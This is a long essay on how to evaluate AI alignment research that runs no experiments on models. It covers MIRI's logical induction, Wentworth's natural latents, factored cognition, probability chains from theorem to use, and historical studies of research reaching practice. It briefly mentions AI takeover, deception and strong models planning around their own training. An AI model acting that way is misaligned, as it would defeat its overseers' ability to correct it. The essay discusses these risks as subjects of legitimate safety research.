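# How to judge AI alignment research that runs no experiments on AI models

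## Alignment research without experiments on AI models

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. In much of the field, as in the rest of machine learning, researchers train a model, change something and measure what happens. A smaller part of the field consists of theorems, definitions and arguments, which researchers hope will one day shape how people build or test real systems. Funders pay for this work and researchers work on it for years, usually without any measurement that would show whether it is getting closer to use.

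A *model-level experiment* trains, runs or inspects an actual machine-learning model. A *theory programme* is a sustained line of research that produces mathematics, definitions or arguments and runs no model-level experiments. A theory programme can still collect plenty of experimental data, such as data on gases or on how people split up a problem, as long as the experiments involve no AI model. Inspecting the internals of a network that someone else trained counts as a model-level experiment.

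People ask whether a theoretical result is correct, whether it is important to theory, and whether it will change an AI system. A careful reader can settle correctness by checking the proof. Importance to theory becomes clear over some years, depending on whether other theorists extend the result or need it for their own. Whether it changes an AI system depends on engineers, who may never read the paper, and on what kind of system companies end up building. A yes to one of these questions is only weak evidence for a yes to the next. People often confuse them in arguments, taking praise for a proof as praise for its usefulness, and doubt about its usefulness as an insult to the mathematics.

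### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the name "agent foundations" for its research on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making, which it intended to support the design of reliable AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda. Its questions were how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it can trust reasoners smarter than it is, and how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out.

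That last problem, logical uncertainty, led to the programme's most concrete result. Whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is not random, because arithmetic determines the answer. But in ordinary probability theory, if $A$ implies $B$, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every truth of arithmetic, it implies that the digit is a 7 if that is true. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has computed it. Real reasoners, human or machine, cannot meet that standard, and probability theory includes no other standard for them.

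In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replaced the standard with one based on a market. Each mathematical sentence becomes a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The reasoner counts as good if no trader can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking a limited sum. Traders may use only strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, the computing time does not explode as the problem grows). The researchers built an algorithm that meets this condition and proved what follows from it. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm comes to assign about 10% to "the $n$th digit is a 7" for large $n$, as a sensible person would.

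The three questions get different answers for this result. On correctness, the paper gives full proofs that any competent logician can check. On importance to theory, there were early signs of outside interest. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist with no part in the work, noted in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his blog, that the paper directly addressed a problem his own readers kept raising. On use, Garrabrant and colleagues were blunter than most critics, calling their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They wrote that it wastes resources, does not choose what to think about, and has properties that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long one must wait.

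MIRI still hoped that a formal model of a reasoner who cannot see all the consequences of his own beliefs would prove useful. Its announcement, *New paper* (2016), gives an example from chess. An AI system that learns what people want by watching them should not conclude that someone who blunders wanted to lose, and the model might help it avoid that mistake. MIRI also cited a precedent, saying that Solomonoff induction, an older ideal of prediction that no computer can run, gave rise to ensemble methods that perform well in practice. MIRI did not explain how this happened, and the precedent shows only that impractical theory can sometimes become practical, not how often it does.

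People who agreed that the research would help did not agree on how. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed published and informal discussion of the core of the agenda and found four different arguments for it. The most modest is that the work produces useful insights along the way, for example about how a flawed decision procedure might fail. Another is that it makes researchers less confused about what an agent is, so that they notice and fix safety problems they would otherwise miss. A stronger argument is that it will lead to a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. The strongest is that it will lead to a theory that can predict the behaviour of *any* AI system, including an opaque neural network whose makers do not understand it. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between these last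 two to that between "there exists" and "for all". A theorem could provide everything the most modest argument claims and be worthless for the strongest, so somebody who funds "agent foundations" without asking which of these benefits the work is meant to provide does not really know what she is funding.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recorded "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, as the funder's head of technical safety work recalled in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team in a change of strategy. Neither event is evidence for or against the truth of the theorems.

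### Natural abstraction

John Wentworth's programme starts from a puzzle, going back to the philosopher Quine, that two minds can make identical predictions using entirely different concepts. If this is true of people and AI systems, nobody can be sure of reading an AI's plans correctly or of stating a goal in terms the AI uses. Wentworth conjectures that the world itself makes some concepts natural, so that very different minds converge on them.

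Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this exact. A *latent* is a variable that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Split the observations into chunks $X_1, \dots, X_n$. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over those chunks if it meets two conditions:

$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda] \quad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } j \quad \text{(redundancy)}$$

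Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, one chunk gives you no further information about another. Redundancy means that any single chunk is enough to work out $\Lambda$, up to a small leftover uncertainty $\varepsilon$ ($H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty). For messier everyday cases, Wentworth requires only that any large enough subset of the chunks be enough to work out $\Lambda$.

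Temperature in a gas is the standard example. In a box of gas at equilibrium, small regions that lie far apart all have the same temperature. This satisfies redundancy, because you can learn the temperature of every region by measuring one. It also satisfies mediation, because once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing about the molecules in one region from the exact positions and speeds of those in another. Both conditions hold because each collision multiplies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time only a few conserved quantities, such as total energy, can still be predicted. In his yearly progress report, *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on the same few numbers.

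Wentworth and Lorell derive a guarantee from the two conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob predict the same observations, and Bob's model also contains some latent that mediates between the chunks. If Alice's latent is natural, then it is a function of Bob's. Alice's latent can be read off either chunk, so it is part of what the chunks have in common, and Bob's latent must contain everything they have in common because it mediates between them. The converse also holds. Bob can use either chunk as his latent, since a chunk trivially mediates between itself and anything else. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must therefore be recoverable from each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee also holds only approximately.

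*Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the appeal for AI with a biased die. Alice explains a stream of numbers as rolls of the die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, she knows that it must encode the die's bias, however alien the rest of the network looks. Wentworth hopes eventually to find an AI's concepts of the things people care about in the same way, state a goal in those concepts, and direct the system's planning toward it.

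The theorem does not guarantee that a network contains such activity. In a published dialogue, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, an evaluator of his grant application remarked that a system might be one enormous precomputed table with no mediating variable inside. Wentworth agreed, but said he had separate reasons to expect otherwise. Only experiments on models can settle whether real networks contain natural latents for trees or honesty. A commenter on *The Plan* also objected that "love" and "humor" may depend on how human minds happen to work, in which case no fact about the outside world would lead an AI to them. The same commenter thought the theory generalised too quickly from a few tidy examples. Gases are an unusually tidy example. Wentworth regards natural latents as a foothold and was still looking for the next one at the end of 2025.

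### Factored cognition

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, worked on what it called factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard reasoning into small steps, each of which a person can check. If the hypothesis holds, people could supervise an AI's answer to a question that none of them could answer alone. Suppose an AI reports that a clinical trial supports a new treatment. One person could check that the doctors assigned patients at random, another could check the arithmetic in a single table, and a third could check that the conclusion follows from what the others found, so none of them would need to understand the whole trial.

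Ought first tested the idea on human participants, without using a model. Unlike agent foundations research, this work included an experiment that could have failed within a week. Good results would show that human reasoning can be split into steps effectively, but would leave open whether the method still works when a machine supplies the steps and makes mistakes no person would make. Ought later moved on to building a product.

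### Reasons to do theory anyway

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no smarter-than-human system to study, and they thought most of the practical work of aligning one could not begin without a design. So they looked for problems that almost any advanced system would face. They also doubted that testing could justify confidence in a system. Their example is an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. No one would have predicted this from a simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant, and a more capable system would have more such unexpected solutions available to it.

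Soares and Fallenstein drew their positive case from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, so the description was no use as a program, but without it, it would be hard to say what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

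The analogy is good, but someone chose it after the fact. They admit that application has often come before theory, but argue that some theory ought to come first where mistakes can kill people. One can accept that and still doubt that their theory is the one needed. Wentworth argues more generally that engineering goes well mostly where the theoretical foundations are already solid, and that without them trial and error has too large a space to search.

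Part of the 2014 case is out of date. Researchers now have general-purpose AI models to experiment on, so the complaint that there is nothing to study applies only to future systems. The case now depends more on doubts about whether findings from current models will apply to later ones. Researchers can learn little about a strong model that can plan around its own training by studying a weak one that cannot, and a safety method that works on this year's networks may depend on some feature that next year's lack.

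### Reasons to think most of the work is empirical

Many alignment researchers are unpersuaded. In a public exchange in 2022, one side argued that the great majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover is empirical, measured by either hours spent or eventual credit. They credited early conceptual arguments, such as the argument that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, with showing that there was a problem at all. They valued later theory that tried to solve the problem much less, and gave logical induction as an example.

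One argument for experiments is that theory never tested on a real system can go badly wrong before anyone notices. Another is that experiments build practical skill. An unexciting paper on getting one AI to criticise another's answers may teach a reader nothing deep, but the researchers learn how to do it, and a laboratory may badly need that skill later. Readers who look for insight will underrate such work. A third argument concerns timing. A theory with strong guarantees is of little help if it arrives after the systems it was meant for, while experiments get easier as the available models become more capable.

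The other side replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable and had made little progress on alignment. Someone else suggested that the dispute might be about timing, since a young field needs concepts before it needs many experiments, as optics did before 1800. Timing does seem close to the crux. The empirical side is probably right about where most of the effort should go if strong systems will resemble today's and people will get to study them while mistakes are still reversible. But if the dangerous behaviour appears only in systems that nobody can safely experiment on, somebody has to reason about it beforehand.

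### Working without the usual checks

Science is reliable mostly because scientists build a model of something, derive a prediction from it and test that prediction. Engineers try a design, watch it fail and fix it. Alignment theorists who have thought about their own methods point out that neither method works in the normal way when the system in question does not exist yet. Researchers can test a toy version or the most similar system available today, but they then need an argument connecting it to the real system, and no experiment checks that argument. There may also be only one chance to get the real system right, in which case researchers could not learn from its failure and try again.

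Alignment researchers who run no experiments on AI models borrow methods from fields that gain knowledge without observation, especially theoretical computer science. One method is to show that an easier version of a problem is already hard. For example, some people argue that it is dangerous to have an AI optimise a simplified stand-in for what humans want. Critics object that human wants are not fixed. The reply is that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so difficulty with a fixed target is evidence of difficulty with a moving one too. Another method is to rule out a type of argument. The fact that a system can be very intelligent and still have bad goals refutes every argument that an AI will be good simply because it is smart, though it does not predict what any given AI will do.

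This can be sound reasoning, and it gives a critic a definite claim to dispute, such as whether the moving target is really the harder one. But no experimental result will contradict the argument if it is wrong, so the check has to come from another person who thinks hard about it or from the author's own honesty.

That makes it easy to fool oneself. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or in a hundred. They may well be right, but then a decade without any use wouldn't show that they were wrong, and a researcher could spend a whole career without finding out. Other people can't do much to catch mistakes either, because so few can judge the work. Rice and Manheim note that MIRI's agenda draws on philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and that none of those disciplines has fully evaluated it. Wentworth said in the dialogue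 that almost nobody had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than six people had found real technical problems in it. The evaluator thought six was not bad, and wondered whether quantum mechanics had needed more. Perhaps it hadn't, but when hardly anyone reports an error, an author cannot easily tell whether the work is sound or people just haven't read it.

The author usually has reasons to prefer the first explanation. Demski lost his job when MIRI closed its team, and he still had no funding when he wrote about it a month later. Wentworth frankly told someone who was deciding whether to fund him that few people used his results. He could have exaggerated their use, and an evaluator who didn't know the mathematics would have had trouble noticing.

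## Writing out the path from a theorem to a working AI system

A theory programme's *path to use* is the chain of events by which its results would change how people build, test or run a real AI system. Many researchers call this a theory of change. A claim like "This mathematics will help make AI safe" is hard to argue with because nobody can tell which part of it to doubt. Writing out the path splits that claim into smaller ones that different people can judge. For example, an engineer who could not follow the proof may still know that the calculation would take too much computing power to be practical.

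### An invented programme

Suppose some mathematicians are looking for a test of whether two AI models share a concept. A company might know, after years of study, how one of its models represents honesty. The test would let the company find out whether its next model has the same concept or only something that looks similar in ordinary conversation.

Before the test can change anything, the group has to prove a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a calculation reveals whether two models share a concept (*proof*). The assumptions then have to hold, at least approximately, in trained networks, which nobody designed to satisfy them (*fit*). Someone has to be able to run the calculation on a full-sized model, not just a toy one (*computation*). A developer has to adopt the test, which costs money and may give unwelcome results (*adoption*). All this has to happen before the systems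 the test was meant for are already in use (*timing*).

Each step gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of use is the product:

$$P(\text{use}) = P(\text{proof}) \cdot P(\text{fit} \mid \text{proof}) \cdot P(\text{computation} \mid \text{proof, fit}) \cdots$$

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Chance of getting this far | Chance of use if this step were certain |
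|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| Fit | 0.3 | 15% | 5% |
| Computation | 0.4 | 6% | 3.75% |
| Adoption | 0.5 | 3% | 3% |
| Timing | 0.5 | 1.5% | 3% |

The programme has a 1.5% chance of ever affecting a real system. None of the five numbers is especially low, so a researcher could agree with each of them and still be surprised by the result. A cheap programme with a 1.5% chance of preventing something terrible may still be a good use of money, so the result is not a reason to stop.

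The right-hand column is more useful than the total. Mathematicians will naturally work on the proof, but even being certain of the proof would only double the chance that the theorem is used. Fit is the least likely step, and confirming it would more than triple that chance, but quite possibly nobody in the group is looking into it.

The total is sensitive to modest changes in the estimates. Someone whose estimates were all one and a half times as high would put fit at 0.45 and computation at 0.6, neither of which is far-fetched, and would get a total of 11%. Someone who divided every estimate by one and a half would get 0.2%. So two reasonable people can differ by a factor of more than fifty without disagreeing much about any one step, though they can still agree about which step is weakest.

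### Where the multiplication goes wrong

People who fill in such a table often forget that the probabilities are conditional. Suppose there is an even chance that trained networks are tidy inside, with concepts in separate, recognisable places. In tidy networks, the theorem's assumptions hold with probability 0.6, and the calculation is feasible with probability 0.4 whether or not they hold. In messy networks, the assumptions never hold and the calculation is never feasible. The chance of fit is then 0.3. Fit happens only in tidy networks, so the chance of computation given fit is 0.4, as in the table. But a person who asks only whether anyone could run the calculation on a large model will answer 0.2, because she includes the even chance that networks are messy. If she puts 0.2 in the table, she counts that chance twice, and her final probability is half what it should be.

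When several links depend on the same fact, as in this example, one discovery can matter a lot. The programme's chance would double to 3% if researchers learned that networks are tidy, and fall to zero if they learned that networks are messy, even if the proof were elegant.

Raising the chance of success at one link can also lower it at another. A theorem is easier to prove under stronger assumptions, but those assumptions are less likely to hold in a real network. Suppose that after a bad year the group adopts stronger assumptions, which raises its chance of a proof from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of fit from 0.3 to 0.1. The group will feel more successful than in any previous year, but the chance of use falls from 1.5% to 0.9%.

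A chain also covers only one route. Even if nobody runs the test, the theorem might give experimental researchers a simple rule of thumb for where to look in a network. Suppose that, given a proof, they have a 0.2 chance of finding such a rule, a 0.2 chance that it beats their existing tools, and a 0.5 chance that this happens in time. Including the 0.5 chance of a proof, this route has a 1% chance of working. The total rises to about 2.5% if the two routes are otherwise roughly independent, but stays at 1.5% if the rule of thumb works only where the full test works too. Both routes need the proof, so the second doesn't help if nobody finds one. A proof that no such test can exist would be a better fallback, since it could warn developers against relying on one, and it is possible exactly when the hoped-for theorem is false.

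The rule of thumb is worth less than a test with a guarantee, so the 2.5% mixes a large benefit with a small one. Adding more routes is also easy. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an argument against the usual reasons for studying the insides of neural networks, started as a critique of the article "A Long List of Theories of Impact for Interpretability". Extra routes add little if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

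The number of steps shouldn't affect the answer, but in practice it does, so a critic can make almost any plan look unlikely to succeed by dividing it into enough steps. The 0.5 for adoption covers a developer hearing of the test, understanding it, thinking it worth using and getting permission to use it. Someone who considers those four things separately might give each 0.7, which seems generous, but the product is only 0.24. To get back to 0.5, she would have to give each about 0.84, and cautious people tend not to go that high.

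Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake and list too few steps. "We'll probably prove it, and then there's a fair chance someone will use it" might come to 0.5 times 0.3, or 15%, which is ten times the figure in the table because it leaves out computation and timing. It helps to write the chain at two levels of detail and, where the answers disagree, work out which probability was estimated carelessly. Even the five-step version ends when a developer uses the test, so it omits the chance that the developer ignores the result.

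### Wentworth's path

In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth's grant evaluator asked him how his research would help stop AI from killing everyone. He answered that researchers would first look for natural latents in neural networks and see how well they match human concepts. Researchers can carry those concepts over to more powerful systems, provided the new systems still have latents that meet the conditions for natural latents, which someone could in principle check. They can then build more complicated concepts from these. In the version he usually has in mind, people decode enough of an AI's internal language to express something they want in that language, then point the AI's internal search process at it, and later do the same for the AI's successor.

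The mathematics helps most with translating concepts between systems. Wentworth's example is a medieval thinker who explains what oaks have in common by a mysterious essence. The theorem about Alice and Bob implies that the oak genome a modern biologist works out from a few trees is already implicit in that essence, although the medieval thinker has never heard of DNA. Similarly, a goal that people stated in one system's concepts might keep its meaning when translated for a system that uses quite different concepts.

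The evaluator looked for a counterexample by imagining a social security number carved into two oaks. Any sample that leaves out at most one tree would then reveal the number, so the number seems to be part of the concept of an oak. Wentworth replied that the definition should allow for leaving out more trees, which would exclude the number. But he added that the number would become part of the concept if someone carved it into enough oaks, and that people can change which concepts are natural by changing their environment. A powerful AI could presumably do this too, so a goal stated in natural concepts might drift as the AI changes the world.

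Still, a theorem supports this step, and experiments could show whether networks contain the right latents. The weakest part of the path is probably the assumption that the AI has a search process, with its goal stored somewhere people can change it. Without both, people can't point the search at a goal. Natural latents concern how a system represents what it observes, not how it chooses its actions. A network could represent honesty well and still choose its actions through thousands of separate habits, with no single goal to replace.

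A commenter on the dialogue suggested the example of a language model that plays chess in text. A researcher might find the model's internal picture of the board, translate it into the simple grid that an ordinary chess program uses, and predict the model's moves. She would have succeeded at decoding, but she would still not know where to change "win" to "lose".

Some of the value may remain even if there turns out to be no search process to redirect. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* lists redirecting an AI's search and guaranteeing that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs among the possible benefits of understanding networks deeply. Checking beliefs requires shared concepts, but not a goal that people can replace.

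Developers also have to adopt the method, which they can't do if it is never published. Wentworth worries that his results are dangerous to share in exactly the worlds where they are most useful, so he may be less willing to publish the theory the better it works.

### MIRI's path

MIRI's case was harder to write down. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's head of technical safety work, reported in 2017 that he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed argument for agent foundations. They did not find the resulting arguments persuasive, or very close to what MIRI believed. Dewey used a simpler argument instead. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and beyond some level of capability people may no longer be able to intervene. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes, and even minor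 ones could be catastrophic, so somebody should work out that description first.

This is an argument that people need a theory, but it leaves out how MIRI's theory would be used to build a working AI system. Dewey identifies most of the missing steps in his criticism. The theory has to mature, it has to describe early advanced AI systems well enough to be useful, and other research must not have made it unnecessary.

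Dewey estimated that a mature theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other research. Because he started counting after the proof, his 10% is comparable to the invented programme's 3% from that point, rather than its 1.5% overall.

Dewey thought the step from the description to a real system was the least likely to hold, and tentatively gave it a 25% chance. He knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning, built up from axioms, had helped anyone design an AI system or explain or fix a fault in one. The closest example was AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, but no computer can run it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration,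 but he thought this was a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

Any version that a computer could run would be an approximation and might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey also saw that a description can be correct but useless. For example, someone might describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, yet learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

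A large part of Dewey's remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Neel Nanda's Google DeepMind team, which studies the insides of neural networks, says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that if truly dangerous systems arrive soon, the first of them will probably look fairly similar to current language models. If the team is right, this part of Dewey's 10% has shrunk.

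Nate Soares, replying for MIRI, called the argument a decent summary but softened the claim about minor mistakes. He expected an AI's code to have some bugs, but was worried about early decisions that seem small and make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes.

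Soares also thought AIXI was the wrong precedent, because it mostly combined ideas that the field already had. He preferred the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers find Bayesian justifications useful in machine learning, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful. When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, MIRI answered that an open problem does not usually correspond to one failure. It said that understanding counterfactual reasoning better, for example, would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, and so help with deception and other problems.

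This makes the doubtful link much easier to satisfy. People can find out that a theory doesn't describe the real system it is supposed to describe, but it is much harder to find out that a theory will never help engineers the way Bayes does.

One commenter suggested something in between by comparing MIRI's work to temporal logic. Programmers use temporal logic to state exactly how several processes should share the same data, so that they neither corrupt each other's work nor wait for each other forever. It covers only one part of a program's behaviour. A similar claim about a named part of an AI system would have been easy to examine. Dewey's candidate was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which has to estimate the results of calculations too long to carry out. That is a problem of logical uncertainty, so he wondered whether MIRI's theory could help people understand how such a program might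 fail. He thought attempts to use this sort of theory on real systems were most likely to raise his estimate.

Dewey was not sure that he and MIRI disagreed much about this link. He had halved his estimate because he expected a different approach to work, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. If it did work, MIRI's theory would have little to add. Paul Christiano, whose writing had shaped Dewey's views here, gave his own version of that approach about even odds of working, and described MIRI's opinion on whether it would work as "obviously not". Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to be easier to criticise.

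So someone could agree with Dewey that MIRI's theory would probably not apply to real systems and still want to put all available effort into it, if she were sure that no other approach would work. MIRI's theorems are not evidence for that belief, because it is about other people's research.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Some researchers think that asking for a path to use does harm. After giving up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, Nanda's team moved to research that it can test on today's models, as Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team recommends that a focused project start from a path to use. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who works on a theory of agency, objected in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He expects this way of thinking to steer people away from important science, which often comes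 from open-ended curiosity.

Ngo's provocative version was that nobody could have identified a path in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to do so before they had even invented the theory. Another commenter recalled that the entrepreneur Patrick Collison had similarly found it hard to see how writing *A Treatise of Human Nature*, as Hume did, would have scored well in a calculation of expected benefits.

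Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, engineering-style steps, so anyone who thinks such steps could be enough should lean towards them. He counted much ordinary academic science as engineering, which makes his claim more plausible and less at odds with Ngo's. Someone else pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, but the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and to scores that are easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

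The post acknowledges that the best insights may come from undirected work, and its authors want some of the field to do it. But they suspect that too many people already do, because researchers enjoy it. They write that the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones," not sticking with a great idea.

This is the best of the replies. Newton and Darwin come to mind because they succeeded, and few people remember the equally curious people who found nothing. The two examples show that great work can lack a visible path, but we would need to check the historical record to learn how often work without one turns out to be great.

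Ngo's objection is a valid excuse in many cases. In the early years of a theory, a researcher may have no idea who will use it, and any guess will probably be wrong. She can reasonably do the work because she wants to understand something, and a funder can reasonably pay for it as science.

But unlike Newton, a researcher who asks for money on the grounds that her theory will avert a disaster within twenty years has already claimed that a path exists, so a funder is entitled to ask what it is. She also has no excuse for ignoring a step that she knows fails. In the same discussion, a commenter proposed that researchers who cannot find any task on which to test their progress today should be able to explain why such a task is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing without one. The same rule works equally well for researchers who cannot write out a path. Ngo wants research that could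 reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if successful, can be shown to work before people have to rely on it.

The calculation can include his objection as one more route, "some use that nobody has thought of". A mathematician in the invented group might give this route a 5% chance, more than three times that of the path she wrote down. Her case for funding would then depend mostly on how often good mathematics turns out to be useful for something, and would have little to do with shared concepts or AI. Other good mathematics would have just as strong a claim to the money.

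## How often, and how slowly, abstract research has reached practice

The mathematician who gave "some use that nobody has thought of" a 5% chance had no evidence for the number. She could get some by finding out what became of earlier theories. *Reference-class forecasting* means starting from how often, or how fast, similar projects succeeded, then adjusting for what is special about the present one.

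The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to illustrate the idea with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he worked with a group in Israel that was writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. Its members estimated they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert, who had just guessed about two years himself, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none had finished in under seven years. The group took another eight years, and the schools never used the course.

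The difficulty with theory is choosing a reference class. Logical induction could be grouped with all of mathematics, with theoretical computer science, or with exact descriptions of ideal reasoners that somebody hoped would guide engineers. Dewey knew of no success in that last class, but it is small. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success next time, after $s$ successes in $n$ cases, as $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This gives 8% after ten straight failures and 20% after three. The rule also assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, which is far too generous to abstract theory. A forecaster can therefore learn little from the narrow class alone and has to look at broader ones, whose members resemble alignment theory less.

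### From papers to patents

*The Dual Frontier* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2017) looked at published research as a whole and used citations to link 32 million articles to 4.8 million US patents. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance one. An article is at distance two if no patent cites it but a distance-one article does, and so on. Of the articles that had been cited at least once, 80% had some path to a patent, usually two to four steps long. Mathematics was the field farthest from patents, at about five steps on average.

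Ahmadpoor and Jones started from research rather than inventions, so their count includes papers that led nowhere. But their 80% figure isn't a success rate, because they left out articles that nobody had cited, and authors cite papers for many reasons besides depending on them. If half of all citations recorded real dependence, every link in a given chain of five citations would be real about 3% of the time. A paper can have many such chains, so the chance that at least one is real would be higher. The study does show that mathematics usually reaches inventions through several other pieces of research.

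Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that papers directly cited by patents tended to have more influence within science than other papers. This is weak evidence against the worry that asking about practical use drives people away from important science, at least in fields where important science is already close to practical use.

### Two studies of inventions

In the 1960s two American agencies worked backwards from finished inventions. In *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a navigation satellite. They compared most of these with older equipment that did roughly the same job, and traced each new piece of technology back to the moments when somebody had an idea and first showed that it could work. They found 710 such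 events, and thought a longer search would have found two to three times as many.

In a 1967 analysis, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, classed about nine in ten events as technology rather than science, and only 0.3% as science done without an application in mind. The final report put the delay at about nine years for basic research aimed at an assigned problem, and at 20 years or more for some undirected basic research.

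The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, came to the opposite conclusion. It covered magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). All five originated in research that was not done for the sake of an application. Such research made up about 70% of the events TRACES identified, and was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the invention. The history of ferrites went back to work on crystals in 1895, more than half a century before computers used ferrites.

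Hindsight counted only events after 1945. This explains only part of its disagreement with TRACES, although people often give it as the reason. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the invention. If TRACES had left out these earlier events, undirected research would have fallen from about 70% of its events to roughly half, which is still far more than Hindsight's 0.3%.

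The rest of the gap must come from what the two agencies studied and how they counted. Hindsight looked at weapons, while TRACES looked at civilian inventions. Hindsight counted ideas that somebody had gone on to test as science or engineering, while each TRACES team used its own judgement about which research had an application in mind. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the National Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and argues that the foundation used them to discredit the military's results in advance. The foundation had an interest in the outcome because it paid for a great deal of undirected research, but the Department of Defense also had something to gain from its finding that it had financed 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons.

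Another weakness of counting events is that the transistor counts for no more than a better fuse. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that people who knew no quantum mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor, and warned readers against using its figures to judge the value of science as a whole. Counting events would also miss theory that has become part of everyone's training. The Office suspected that much old theory, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, had reached the weapons through the engineers' education.

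Many of the weapons relied on a few groups of scientific work, and the finding about these groups is the most useful one for a theorist. One group was information and filter theory, which is quite abstract mathematics. Most of the work had nothing to do with any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the design engineers had. People also tended to pass on results through personal contact. So it seems fair to ask whether anyone in the invented group regularly talks to people who train large models. But Hindsight examined only research that was used, so nobody knows how much unused research also came from people with excellent contacts.

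### Theories that waited

A lack of computing power can delay the use of sound mathematics for decades. In 1960 Robert Gallager, then a doctoral student at MIT, described low-density parity-check codes, which add extra bits to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. Each check involves only a handful of bits, which limits the computation needed, but the repair was still too demanding for the computers of the time. Most researchers forgot about the codes until others rediscovered them in the 1990s. The codes became part of a European standard for satellite television in the early 2000s, and later of Wi-Fi and 5G.

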